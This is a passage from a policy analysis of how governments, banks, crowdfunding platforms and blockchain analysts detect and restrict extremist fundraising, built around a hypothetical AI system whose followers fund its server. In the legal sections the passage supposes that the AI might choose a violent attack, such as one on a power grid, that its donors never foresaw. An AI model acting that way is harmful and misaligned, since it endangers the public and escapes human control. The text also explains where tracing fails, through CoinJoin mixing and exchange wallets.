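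In Canada, the cabinet can list an entity, which freezes its property, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it has knowingly carried out, attempted or facilitated terrorist activity. The Criminal Code defines an entity as a person, group, trust, partnership, fund or unincorporated association, so an online following would not need a formal structure to count as one. Canada listed the Proud Boys, a far-right group founded in the United States, in February 2021. The government used temporary emergency powers to freeze accounts connected to the 2022 trucker protests, whose organisers it had not listed.

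A domestic list makes a bank's work much easier and gives donors fair warning. It also lets ministers turn a small gift to a political group into a serious crime, and American judges have been wary of that. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations to domestic ones. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

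The First Amendment also restricts government surveillance of many lawful kinds of extremist fundraising, such as sales of merchandise with political messages, according to HS Today's report on GAO's 2023 findings. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), however, the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in records that belong to their bank. Congress responded two years later with a law that generally requires federal agencies to use a subpoena, warrant or similar process to obtain such records, but its exceptions include suspicious activity reports.

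### The dispute over bank data after 6 January 2021

After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, federal agencies asked banks to help them identify the attackers and prevent violence at the presidential inauguration two weeks later. In March 2024, a staff report from the Republican-led House subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government alleged that Bank of America had given the FBI, without legal process, a list of customers who used its cards in the Washington area between 5 and 7 January. According to the report, customers who had bought a firearm with one of the bank's cards were at the top of the list.

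The subcommittee also alleged that FinCEN had circulated material suggesting that banks search payment messages for terms such as "Trump" and "MAGA" and look for purchases at outdoor shops that sell guns. The subcommittee considered this surveillance of people for their opinions and lawful shopping.

Bank of America said it had followed the law, which requires banks to cooperate with law enforcement. The Treasury replied that FinCEN's exchanges with banks began in January 2021, during Trump's first administration, and were meant to help find those responsible for the attack. According to the subcommittee, a senior FBI official testified that he had withdrawn the Bank of America list because it contained no allegation of a federal crime.

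The list of people who bought something in Washington that week was far too broad, but it was at least tied to the time and place of a known crime. Searching payment messages for a politician's name is harder to justify, because it selects people for an opinion that tens of millions of Americans held.

### Two orders that banks found hard to reconcile

The dispute helped shape Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which Trump signed on 7 August 2025. In the order, he cited the searches for "Trump" and "MAGA" as an abuse. He told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason to drop customers. He also told them to look for banks that had restricted services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or lawful business. Such banks could face fines.

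Seven weeks later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), published by the White House as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). To justify it, he cited the assassinations of the activist Charlie Kirk and a healthcare executive, two attempts on his own life, a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas, and what he described as a rise of more than 1,000 percent in attacks on immigration officers. He argued that such violence comes from organised campaigns with funders, and that the authorities must investigate the whole network to stop conspiracies before anyone is hurt.

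The memorandum directs Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate funders who aid and abet those committing the crimes it describes. The Treasury must trace illicit funding and give banks guidance on filing suspicious activity reports, and the Internal Revenue Service must ensure that no tax-exempt body finances political violence. The Attorney General may also recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations, although no statute gives that designation the legal effect of a foreign terrorist designation.

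Critics object mainly to how the memorandum describes its targets. It lists anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility to traditional views on the family among the "common threads" of the violence. It also directs the Attorney General to treat certain politically motivated offences as terrorism priorities, including trespass and civil disorder, which need not endanger anyone's life. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) accuses Trump of effectively adding charities, their donors and activists to a list of internal enemies.

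The administration can answer that the directive concerns crimes and requires officials to act consistently with the law. According to Truthout's *Trump Counterterrorism Strategy Expands Administration's War on Progressives*, a leaked memo that then-Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote in December 2025 to carry out the directive also applies only to people willing to use violence. But a bank employee cannot tell from a transaction record whether someone is willing to use violence, and it is much easier to turn a list of political opinions into a search.

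Banks therefore had to look harder at the money behind certain causes without appearing to punish customers for their politics. American Banker's *Banks weigh 'contradictory' orders on antifa, debanking* collected opinions on how they would respond. Todd Baker, a fellow at Columbia University, called the two directives self-contradictory and expected banks to move slowly, partly because a future administration might punish them for dropping lawful left-wing groups. Poorvika Mehra of the Charity & Security Network, which helps nonprofits with compliance, feared that some banks would quietly stop serving nonprofits altogether because examining each customer costs more.

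Carleton Goss, a lawyer who used to work for the regulator of national banks, suggested that a bank could look for violence or illegal conduct, file a report if it found any, and only then consider restricting the account. He also suggested keyword searches for documented links to antifa.

The orders are probably easier to reconcile on paper than in a bank's compliance department. A bank can report a suspected crime without closing the account, or close an account because of a crime without considering the customer's politics. The orders conflict when the bank's only evidence is a political association. Goss's keyword search would then repeat, with a different search term, much of what Trump's August order condemned.

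### What the Treasury has issued since

The first move seems to have been informal. Kaminsky (2025), in *Trump Admin Tells Banks to Report 'Domestic Terrorist Activity'*, cited two unnamed people who said that FinCEN was encouraging banks to report suspected domestic terrorist activity and putting more resources into related investigations. The new alerts FinCEN published over the next three months instead covered cross-border transfers by immigrants without legal status and fraud in Minnesota's child nutrition programmes. Its next notice, in May 2026, was about human trafficking during the football World Cup.

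In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised further action, telling officials from more than 60 countries that the Treasury was confronting political terrorism at home with some of the tools it had used against foreign terrorists. He said it was also examining charities that had become channels for illicit money, and argued that public trust in charities also makes them attractive to people who want to conceal payments. Many European governments showed their unease by sending fairly junior ministers, according to Thomas Renard, director of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, quoted in AML Intelligence's *Challenge for EU/UK banks as US targets assets* (2026).

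On 29 October 2026 FinCEN issued its *Notice on the Use of Charities and Non-Profit Organizations for Illicit Activity*. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026) describes it as part of an anti-fraud campaign that Bessent announced in Minnesota. According to The Hans India's *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers*, the notice covers sham charities, fundraising that secretly benefits the organiser, and theft by insiders. In it, FinCEN lists warning signs and asks banks to label relevant reports clearly.

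In the notice, FinCEN suggests that information about a charity's donors, fundraising methods and affiliations can help a bank judge risk, but acknowledges that the Bank Secrecy Act does not require banks to collect it. FinCEN also reminds readers that a suspicious activity report is a lead and does not establish wrongdoing. Because the notice is about charity fraud, it is at most a partial answer to Trump's order for guidance on the funding of political violence. Its first category would cover a sham charity whether it spent the money on an attack or on personal luxuries.

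Regulators also confirmed, in a joint statement of 2 September 2026, that a bank may tell a customer it has restricted or closed an account over suspicious activity, as long as it does not reveal whether it filed a report. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers* notes that the statement partly responds to the August 2025 order. A follower whose account is closed may therefore get some idea of the reason, if the bank chooses to give one.

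### Investigations since the memorandum

FBI director Kash Patel testified in September 2026 that his agency had overseen more than 200 arrests and 250 indictments under NSPM-7, according to NPR's *How the White House is targeting the left using a post-9/11 playbook* (2026). It is unclear from those totals how many cases began with financial records or how many concerned violence.

NPR also counted the section 314(a) requests that agencies send to financial institutions about named subjects. Agencies had made nearly 9,600 since the programme began in late 2002, 32% of them in fiscal years 2024 to 2026. Jason Blazakis, who once ran the State Department's office for terrorist designations, believes scrutiny of left-wing protesters explains some of the growth.

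The totals are weak evidence for Blazakis's view, though he may be right. Fiscal 2024 ended a year before Trump signed the memorandum, and very few of the fiscal 2025 requests concerned terrorism. Blazakis himself attributes the jump in money-laundering requests to the campaign against drug cartels. FinCEN's 2026 data do not separate terrorism from money laundering, and the Treasury did not answer NPR's questions about the data.

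Court records from a Minnesota case against 15 activists who opposed immigration raids are more troubling. They show that Homeland Security agents submitted a request about the Service Employees International Union, one of the country's largest unions. Kevin Riach, a defence lawyer, says that other documents indicate a similar request about the Communications Workers of America. The law requires credible evidence of involvement in terrorism or money laundering for such a request, and Riach called the idea that either union finances terrorism ludicrous. Immigration and Customs Enforcement declined to comment because of the litigation, so the agents' grounds remain unknown to the public. They may have had evidence about a particular payment or official.

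The same question applies to a joint FBI and Internal Revenue Service initiative on nonprofits. An official told CBS News that it would explore funding streams that support domestic terrorism or political violence. Common Dreams' *Trump FBI and IRS Team Up to Probe US Nonprofit Groups* reports that Tom Brzozowski, formerly the Justice Department's counsel on domestic terrorism, responded that the government needs a factual basis before it collects and keeps information about an organisation. In its *U.S. FATF ME NPO Shadow Report*, the Charity & Security Network warns FATF's assessors that politically motivated targeting diverts effort from real terrorist-financing risks, and asks them to consider rating the United States only "partially compliant" with the standard on nonprofits.

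### Applying the law to an AI system's following

Suppose again that five hundred followers have given 20,000 dollars for a server, and that none of them has planned or committed a crime. The US Secretary of State cannot list the movement if it is American, and can list a foreign one only with evidence that it engages in terrorism or has the capability and intent to do so. Britain and Canada could list a movement based at home, but they also require a connection to terrorism, and buying a server does not count as one.

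An AI system's lack of legal personality would not protect the people around it. A government could designate the system's followers as a group, or sanction the custodian who controls the money. Sanctions would be harder to apply to assets that nobody controlled. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency and runs largely on automated programs. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block the programs that nobody could alter or control, because nobody could own them and so they were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following year. A freeze would be easier to enforce on a wallet whose keys a custodian holds, because the custodian can comply or be imprisoned for defying it.

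The offence of supporting a terrorist crime is hard to apply when an AI system carries out the attack. If a custodian tells donors that the server will run an attack on a power grid, those who give anyway may be guilty under 2339A. But if the followers let the system decide how to spend the money, and it chooses an attack that none of them foresaw, donors who did not know of the plan lack the knowledge that the offence requires. A defence lawyer might also argue that no person had committed the underlying crime, while a prosecutor might reply that someone who knowingly supplied the means was using the system as a tool. That argument would be new to the courts. The offence of supporting a listed group does not depend on what the donor knows about the spending, but it applies only if the group is listed, and a following with no violent record would not be.

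Investigators can act much more easily when there is fraud. If the organiser claims that an AI system directs the money and spends it on himself, he may have committed wire fraud with the first misleading appeal, long before any violence. American law is therefore better equipped to deal with an organiser who makes up an AI system's instructions than with one who sincerely follows them.

The FBI could open an assessment, a limited inquiry that requires no evidence of wrongdoing but may not be based solely on speech or religion. Agents could read the campaign page, check records the government already holds and ask the organiser what the server is for, though he would be free not to answer. They could not subpoena his bank records at that stage.

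## How crowdfunding platforms detect and remove extremist fundraising

Crowdfunding platforms can read a campaign's appeal to donors, whereas banks usually see only the payments. Platforms can also remove the appeal within hours, without a court order or suspicion of a crime. The appeal matters when a movement has broken no law, because it may be the best evidence of what the money is for.

Platforms have used this position unevenly. Their reviewers mostly look for fraud, few countries require them to report suspicions, and a campaign that one platform removes may soon reappear on another. The best record of how they work comes from Canada, where supporters of a truckers' protest raised millions of dollars online in early 2022. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security's *Evidence* (2022) is the transcript of a 3 March hearing at which executives from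 two platforms and two payment companies answered questions from members of parliament.

### From the first check to the refund

A crowdfunding campaign begins with an organiser, a stated purpose and a recipient. GoFundMe, an American platform that operates in 19 countries, checks the recipient's identity and screens for people under sanctions. Its president, Juan Benitez, said more than 80 of its 400 employees worked on policy, security, fraud and compliance.

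An identity check establishes who someone is but may reveal little about their associates. GoFundMe's lawyer, Kim Wilford, said the company's checks on the convoy's organiser had found no problem. One member of parliament objected that public information already tied the organisers to the yellow vest movement and an anti-Muslim group. Benitez replied that the company had first concentrated on the organiser herself and could not review everything people had ever said on social media. If an AI system's followers were raising the money, the same check would identify the custodian but might miss whoever was instructing them.

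The platform then compares the stated purpose with its terms of service. It can ask for more detail if a campaign grows quickly, as GoFundMe did with the convoy. The organiser signed a letter explaining how she would distribute money to truckers and promising to give any remainder to registered charities.

Payment processors hold donors' card details, so GoFundMe relied on their help to work out which countries the convoy's donors came from. GoFundMe also screened donors and removed some donations. Stripe, a processor that served both GoFundMe and its smaller rival GiveSendGo, told the House of Commons committee that it collected information about organisers and checked it against government sanctions lists and lists from banks and other partners. Stripe found no matches among the convoy's organisers when they set up their campaigns.

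A platform has the most control over an organiser when it decides whether to pay out, because refunds become much harder once the money reaches the organiser's bank. GoFundMe released only part of the convoy's money at first because it doubted that one person could distribute so much. It could also withhold money from the 20,000-dollar server campaign until the organiser provides a supplier's invoice. The invoice would confirm that the organiser was buying a server, but not what the AI system would do with it.

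### FATF's study of terrorist crowdfunding

FATF based its 2023 study on published research, questionnaires from 40 delegations, expert meetings in India and Spain, and written comments from companies and nonprofits. Governments supplied the case studies, all of which involved donations rather than loans or investments. The study is therefore a good guide to how terrorists have used crowdfunding, but it cannot show how often they do so. FATF acknowledges this gap and found that only five of the 68 national risk assessments it sampled examined terrorist financing through crowdfunding in detail.

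The study describes four main kinds of abuse, which often overlap:

- **False or diverted charity.** The head of a Finnish charity collected almost 400,000 euros for Syria between 2014 and 2016 and took donations there in cash. Prosecutors dropped the terrorism charges, but a court convicted him of aggravated money laundering, forgery and other offences.
- **Dedicated platforms.** In 2017, Austria's Identitarian Movement, which the study describes as a violent extremist group, used the American site WeSearchr to raise money for a ship. It planned to intercept migrants in the Mediterranean and return them to the ports they had left.
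- **Social media and messaging apps.** A man in Spain used at least eight services to run a campaign for ISIS and recruit young people. A court convicted him in 2022.
- **Cryptocurrency.** A French network collected 250,000 euros from 63 donors in ten months to help women linked to ISIS escape from camps in Syria. It used prepaid vouchers that buyers could convert into cryptocurrency, and eight people were convicted.

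The Austrian campaign is the closest of these to a movement pooling money for physical action, and anyone who read the appeal could have learned of the plan. The Finnish donors did not know of any terrorist purpose, so even a careful reader of the appeal would probably have missed it. The French investigation began with a suspicious transaction report from an electronic money company. Such reports are generally poor at finding new suspects, so this case is a useful exception, but the donors gave almost 4,000 euros each on average, a hundred times the gift in the server example.

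FATF also published a long list of risk indicators covering the platform, the campaign, the organiser, the donors and the places involved. Some would be very useful to a reviewer, such as an organiser whom police have investigated for terrorism or comments praising a terrorist group. Others would fit almost any successful appeal. A family whose house has burned down may suddenly receive many payments into a little-used account, reach its goal quickly and close the page, all of which are on the list. Like FinCEN with its red flags, FATF advises reviewers to look for several indicators together.

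The server campaign might well trigger two of the indicators, because its organiser would be collecting for a third party and the page might be vague about who ultimately benefits. A reviewer trained to detect fraud would probably suspect a scam and ask for proof that the AI system existed. If the organiser supplied proof, the reviewer might approve the page, even though a real system with devoted followers could be a more serious concern than a scam. None of the indicators in FATF's shorter list of the most common ones concerns what an organiser intends to buy.

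### Which platforms have to report

Platforms that only pass donors to a payment processor often fall outside anti-money-laundering laws. In March 2023, about 23% of the countries that answered FATF's questionnaire did not cover crowdfunding in those laws at all, and another 45% covered only certain services, such as selling shares. Only France, Monaco, Portugal and the United Kingdom covered both investment and donation platforms.

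Among countries that have rules, the details vary considerably. Portugal requires donation platforms to record each donor's full identity and the amount given. France exempts projects below 150 euros. Finland instead audits organisers, who must submit accounts within six months of the end of a fundraising permit. An auditor could see how an organiser had spent the money, which a platform usually cannot, but perhaps only long afterwards.

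Canada extended its rules because of the convoy. An emergency order first imposed temporary duties on platforms and payment companies. Wildeboer Dellelce's *KYC Know Your Crowdfunder* dates the order from 14 to 23 February 2022. Permanent regulations followed on 5 April. These require certain platforms to verify identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions to FINTRAC, according to Goodmans' *Amendments to Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Impose New Obligations for Certain Crowdfunding Platforms*. DLA Piper's *New FINTRAC guidance clarifies changes to Canada's anti-money laundering regime* (2022) says the platforms took on the existing duties of money services businesses, a category that includes money transmitters.

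The change for payment processors may matter as much. PayPal was already registered with FINTRAC when the protest began, but Stripe was not, because Canada had not generally required processors to register. FINTRAC had interpreted the rules as exempting companies that moved money only as part of another service. It withdrew that interpretation on 27 April 2022, according to Davies' *Scope of Canadian Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Bennett Jones' *Anti-Money Laundering Rules Expanded to Include Payment Service Providers and Crowdfunding Platforms* (2022) also describes the rules as expanding to cover more payment services.

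A European Union regulation adopted in 2024 will extend anti-money-laundering rules to crowdfunding intermediaries from 10 July 2027. It covers those that match donors with a cause, as well as platforms for loans and investments. They will have to check their customers and report suspicions to their national financial intelligence unit. EU governments and lawmakers were still negotiating this extension when FATF published its study.

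Under these changes, companies that can read the fundraising appeal file reports, though they would still normally have nothing to report about a lawful fundraiser for an AI system.

### Similar rules, different enforcement

The written terms of GoFundMe and GiveSendGo prohibit similar things. GoFundMe's terms, as read by a member of parliament to the House of Commons committee, rule out campaigns in support of "hate, violence, harassment, bullying, discrimination, terrorism, or intolerance of any kind". GiveSendGo's terms prohibit illegal activity and "items that promote hate, violence, racial intolerance, or the financial exploitation of a crime".

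The companies interpret these words very differently. Wilford said that GoFundMe did not allow campaigns promoting any hate, violence or intolerance, and that it would remove a campaign whose circumstances changed. GiveSendGo's founders, the siblings Jacob Wells and Heather Wilson, describe their mission as sharing "the hope of Jesus through crowdfunding" and put more weight on whether an activity is legal. Asked about the Ku Klux Klan, Wells said he would let any person or group raise money for a legal purpose if they could legally receive payments and passed the required checks. He argued that suppressing speech is "much more dangerous than the speech itself".

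GiveSendGo's record is consistent with that answer. A member of parliament cited a report in *The Guardian* that at least 11 members of the Proud Boys had raised $375,000 on the site, and Wilson said the figure sounded about right. Canada lists the Proud Boys as a terrorist group, but the United States does not. Wells also claimed, without giving numbers, that GiveSendGo devoted about the same share of its staff to compliance as GoFundMe did.

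GoFundMe's approach leaves more to its own judgement. Tako Van Popta, a Conservative member of parliament, asked how the company would treat a peaceful protest against logging that defied a court injunction. Benitez replied that unlawful activity broke the terms, but added that circumstances could be very specific. The convoy had arguably broken local parking rules from the start, but GoFundMe said it acted because of information from police and city officials about violence and harassment, and a change in its discussions with the organiser.

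A lawful following with strange beliefs would be safer on GiveSendGo, because Wells's test does not depend on whether the company likes the cause. GoFundMe's test lets it act earlier against a dangerous following, but also makes it easier to remove a harmless one that has attracted bad publicity. The payment processor can overrule either platform. PayPal stopped working with GiveSendGo after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stripe later processed GiveSendGo's payments and said it sometimes terminated individual campaigns there for promoting violence.

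### The Canadian truckers' convoy

The convoy formed in January 2022 to oppose COVID-19 vaccine mandates for truckers crossing the Canada-United States border. Its GoFundMe page opened on 14 January. GoFundMe began monitoring the page the next day because donations were arriving quickly, but concluded that the campaign complied with its terms. It paid the organiser 1 million Canadian dollars on 27 January, and many trucks reached Ottawa over the following two days.

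GoFundMe suspended the Canadian trucker convoy's campaign on 2 February and spent two days talking to the police and the mayor's office. It had earlier called the page "still compliant", according to BuzzFeed News' *GoFundMe Has Removed The Viral Canadian Trucker Protest Campaign*. On 4 February it removed the page, which had raised more than 10 million dollars according to CTV News' *Trucker convoy fundraiser removed from GoFundMe*. GoFundMe (2022) cited police evidence that a peaceful demonstration had "become an occupation".

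The decision caused a second dispute over the donations. GoFundMe first invited donors to request refunds and planned to send the rest to charities chosen by the organiser and verified by GoFundMe. After donors complained, it announced on 5 February that it would refund everyone automatically. In its *Letter to GoFundMe* (2022), the US House Oversight Committee demanded the company's policies, its communications about both plans and a full account of the money.

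Supporters had already turned to GiveSendGo, where they had given 8.4 million US dollars by 10 February. They also gave roughly a million Canadian dollars in bitcoin, which Fortune (2022) was describing as a lifeline for the truckers by 8 February. Investigators could trace some of the bitcoin on the public ledger.

Ottawa declared a state of emergency on 6 February. Four days later the Ontario government obtained a court order freezing access to the GiveSendGo donations. GiveSendGo responded on Twitter that Canada had "absolutely ZERO jurisdiction" over how it managed its funds, but Stripe suspended the accounts to comply with the order. In March, Wells told the House of Commons committee that the money was in an American bank and that the order had prevented GiveSendGo from paying the organisers.

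Wilson complained that no Canadian authority had contacted GiveSendGo before acting. Pam Damoff, a Liberal member of parliament, replied that the federal government had no jurisdiction until it declared an emergency. Wilson's complaint still has some merit, because GoFundMe also had to approach the police itself, and the authorities warned neither platform before the protest became a crisis.

On 14 February the federal government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. Banks could then freeze the accounts of people involved in the blockades without a court order. They froze about 280 accounts holding roughly 8 million Canadian dollars, mostly using names from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The police said they had not given banks a list of donors. The government lifted the measures on 23 February.

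The next day, Barry MacKillop, a deputy director of FINTRAC, told the House of Commons finance committee that many donors around the world were fed up with pandemic restrictions and had given their own money. In his view, the donations were neither terrorist financing nor money laundering. If he was right, the reporting duties that Canada introduced in April might not have produced any useful warnings about this campaign, although they would have given FINTRAC better information about its scale.

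Justice Paul Rouleau, who led a public inquiry, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring an emergency, though he accepted that reasonable people could disagree. He also criticised the lack of a clear way for people to have their accounts unfrozen. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled instead that the declaration was unreasonable, and that making banks search for and share customers' information without an adequate legal standard violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

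A government that wanted to freeze the money of an AI system's followers would therefore struggle to rely on the Canadian precedent. The convoy had blocked Canada's capital for more than two weeks before the freezes, and the courts still ruled against the Canadian government. The case for a freeze would be far weaker if the followers had only bought a server.

### What outsiders could have seen

Much of the useful information about the convoy was public. Anyone could have seen how fast the donations were growing, and that growth first alerted GoFundMe. Confidential records were more useful for identifying donors and tracing the money.

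| Question | What was public | What required confidential records |
|---|---|---|
| How much support did the campaign have? | The running total on the page | Checks for duplicate, suspicious or reversed payments |
| Who ran it? | The organiser's name and public statements | Identity documents and the receiving bank account |
| What was the money for? | The appeal, and the protesters' posts and videos | The organiser's letter to GoFundMe and her bank's record of spending |
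| Where did donors live? | Names and comments, where donors left them | Card and location data |
| Was the protest turning violent? | News reports and police statements | GoFundMe's conversations with the police and the mayor |

The payment data partly settled a public argument about whether foreigners were paying for the protest, as some politicians had suggested. GoFundMe reported that 88% of the money and 86% of the donors on its platform were Canadian. Wells agreed with a lower estimate of 60% for GiveSendGo, with 37% from the United States. But journalists who analysed a GiveSendGo donor list leaked by hackers in February reported that Americans had made slightly more than half of the donations, while Canadians had given more of the money. A platform's summary of its own records is therefore worth checking, but a leak that exposes thousands of lawful donors is a very bad way to check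 it.

Interpreting the public material was harder than collecting it. A widely circulated memorandum from some convoy leaders proposed working with the unelected Senate and governor general, bypassing the House of Commons. Wilford said GoFundMe had not known about it. Wells and Wilson knew about the protest from the news but thought the media exaggerated its fringe elements. Stripe followed the same events and judged that the campaigns had not broken its rule against promoting violence. The companies disagreed mainly about what the evidence meant, which more payment records would not have resolved.

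### Whether removal reduces the money or moves it

The convoy offers unusually clear figures on displacement. Supporters gave more than 10 million Canadian dollars through GoFundMe in about three weeks, then 8.4 million US dollars, a slightly larger sum, through GiveSendGo in roughly a week. GoFundMe had told donors to expect refunds within seven to ten business days, so many of those who gave again probably did so before getting their first donation back.

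Some of the money raised on GiveSendGo came from new donors. The share of American donors was much higher there than on GoFundMe, and the removal had made the campaign international news. The figures make it very unlikely that removal alone reduced the total, but they do not prove that it increased the total, because nobody knows how much GoFundMe would have collected if it had left the page up.

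Supporters gave roughly 20 million Canadian dollars through GoFundMe and GiveSendGo. GoFundMe had paid out 1 million before it stopped payments, and removing the campaign kept the rest of its donations from the organisers. Holding up the money from the replacement campaign on GiveSendGo took a court order and a payment processor that complied. The bitcoin was harder to intercept, and organisers handed out part of it before the authorities could freeze it.

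There is less evidence on other extremist fundraising. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors extremism, counted 324 campaigns that raised about 6.2 million dollars between 2016 and mid-2022, most of it on GiveSendGo. This suggests that people unwelcome on the larger platforms raise money elsewhere, but it does not show how much they would have raised if those platforms had let them stay.

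Payment processors can be a more effective barrier. According to FATF, Hatreon, a site for far-right users banned from mainstream platforms, suspended operations in 2017 because it could not find a payment processor. GiveSendGo survived losing PayPal because Stripe was willing to work with it. A processor's refusal is therefore effective only if its competitors also refuse. Such a coordinated refusal could also shut a lawful movement out of online fundraising without any court being involved.

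The server campaign needs only 20,000 dollars, so a few committed followers could supply the money themselves even if every platform refused to host the campaign. Removing the page might also push them towards private transfers, where no reviewer would read the appeal. If the platform was unsure of the campaign's purpose, it would usually do better to pause the payout and question the organiser while the page stayed up. GoFundMe had a similar opportunity in January 2022, when it had noticed the money raised for the convoy but had not yet released any of it.

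## How blockchain analysis traces donations to extremists

If every crowdfunding platform turned the server campaign away, its organiser could post a bitcoin address and ask followers to send money there. Outsiders could see much more of this money than they could at a bank, because anyone can read bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, which lists the amount and time of every payment since 2009. The ledger contains addresses rather than names, and blockchain analysis tries to identify who controls those addresses.

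Nobody needs a subpoena to read the ledger, so academics, journalists and advocacy groups can do it as easily as the FBI. Most published findings about extremists' cryptocurrency come from these outsiders and from companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic, which sell tracing software to police forces, banks and exchanges.

### From an address to a name

An analyst first needs an address that belongs to the group. Groups often publish one so that supporters can donate, and analysts search websites, social media and forums for these addresses, but they will miss some. *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions* (2026) used a language model to sort almost 24,000 bitcoin addresses from underground forums, and the model flagged 2,606 as potentially illicit. An expert checked 200 of the 21,276 addresses the model had not flagged and found eight illicit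 ones. At that rate, it missed about 850 illicit addresses and caught at most three-quarters of the total, though a sample of 200 leaves a wide margin of error.

Analysts next cluster addresses by inferring from transaction patterns which ones have the same owner. They then attribute the cluster to a named person, group or service. A group's own web page may be enough to attribute a donation address. For other addresses, analysts rely on court records, seized computers, old forum posts or small test payments that reveal one of a service's addresses.

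From a labelled cluster, an analyst can trace the money back to donors and forward to wherever the group spends it or converts it into ordinary currency, usually at an exchange. A Chainalysis spokesperson told Defense One that the company can see every address that has paid into a campaign and everywhere the recipients have tried to cash out (*Crypto donations to right-wing extremist groups rising, especially in Europe*).

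An exchange should know who its customers are, but it will normally identify them only to an authority with a subpoena, a warrant or a request from a foreign government. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court held that customers have no more constitutional privacy in an exchange's records than in a bank's. FATF's "Travel Rule", which it extended to cryptocurrency in 2019, also calls on exchanges to collect and pass on information about the sender and recipient of a transfer. Private analysts cannot compel an exchange to identify a customer, so their tracing often ends at an account whose owner they cannot name.

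### One transaction and two inferences

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) explains that a bitcoin transaction uses up earlier payments, called inputs, and creates new ones, called outputs. The owner must spend each input whole, like a banknote, and any change comes back as a separate output.

Suppose the server campaign has published address A, and the ledger later shows this transaction:

| Part of the transaction | Address | Bitcoin |
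|---|---|---|
| Input | A | 0.4 |
| Input | B | 0.7 |
| Output | X | 1.0 |
| Output | C | 0.099 |
| Fee to the network | – | 0.001 |

The inputs total 1.1 bitcoin, which equals the outputs plus the fee. An analyst would conclude that A and B have the same owner, because spending an input requires a signature made with its private key, and this transaction needed both keys. The campaign therefore seems to control B as well, although it never published that address. If a later transaction spends from both B and another address, the analyst would add that address to the cluster too.

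A campaign funded by small donations has to combine many of them to buy anything large, which gives analysts many chances to make this connection. *Cryptocurrency and Extremism* (2025), from GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, recommends the method for tracing white supremacist fundraising, where some supporters give as little as 50 cents a week.

The inference fails when several people sign one transaction together. Bitcoin users do this in a CoinJoin, which combines their coins to protect their privacy. In *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool*, Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues (2026) report that more than 391,000 bitcoins have been mixed since 2018 through the services they studied. Analysts try to recognise these transactions and exclude them, but *No Country for Old Privacy* (2026) warns that a broad rule for spotting them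 can also flag ordinary batches of payments.

An exchange causes a different problem because it holds the keys for thousands of customers. If A and B both belonged to the same exchange, the analyst would correctly infer that one party controlled them but would mistake the exchange for the campaign. Similarly, if a custodian kept his own savings in the same wallet as an AI system's money, the two would look like one fund.

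The analyst would also infer that X is the payment and C is the payer's change, partly because X received a round number. The payer also used two inputs, which a payment of 1.0 bitcoin required but a payment of 0.099 would not have. The inference would be stronger if C had never appeared on the ledger before, since many wallets create a fresh address for change. The analyst would then add C to the cluster and look for the owner of X.

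This second inference is weaker. The organiser might have paid two suppliers at once and had no change. Or the organiser might have moved the campaign's savings to X, another of its own addresses, while paying 0.099 to someone else. Some wallets also combine inputs just to consolidate funds, and a bill in dollars rarely comes to a round number of bitcoin.

If C belonged to a supplier, the analyst might add the supplier's other addresses to the campaign's cluster and count its sales as donations. *Quality over Quantity* describes a safer method called KeyLinker, which links addresses in different formats only when they share the same public key. The match is cryptographic, so the method cannot merge two different keys by mistake. However, it cannot link a person's addresses if they have different keys, and it does not identify who holds a key.

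### A study of 556 far-right addresses

In *Cryptocurrency and the Financing of Right-Wing Extremism*, Jofre, Aziani and Nazzari (2026) applied Scorechain's tracing software to 556 addresses linked to 97 American far-right groups. The addresses made or received 75,439 transactions between January 2012 and August 2023, and received $48.6 million in cryptocurrency.

The median address received about $3,124, while the average was more than $87,000 and one address received $8.4 million. Half of the addresses had no more than 13 transactions.

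About 79% of the transactions were incoming. The addresses generally received many small payments, sent fewer and larger ones, and kept low balances in between. Addresses used by the server campaign or an animal shelter would probably show the same pattern.

Jofre and colleagues also found that the addresses sent out 6.6 million dollars more than they received, and suggest that the groups were using them partly to make a profit. The difference could have arisen without any strategy, since Bitcoin's price rose enormously over the period. A group that left its donations alone for a year or two could easily have spent more dollars than it received.

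The 48.6 million may also include money that was not donated. Cryptocurrency users had labelled 49 of the addresses as belonging to exchanges, 25 as payment systems and 140 as scams. Some of the receipts could be other customers' money if the exchange labels were right, but the labels may be wrong, which would make them a poor guide to what the groups were doing. A group would also add to the total by moving money between two of its own addresses.

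The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American advocacy group that campaigns against the far right, compiled more than 600 cryptocurrency addresses for *How Cryptocurrency Revolutionized the White Supremacist Movement*. Its investigators associated the addresses with white supremacists and other prominent far-right figures, and examined the transactions with tracing software. Anyone can check the payments on the ledger, but SPLC chose whom to include. Stefan Molyneux, who received 1,250 bitcoin from supporters, more than anyone else SPLC studied, disputes that he is far right.

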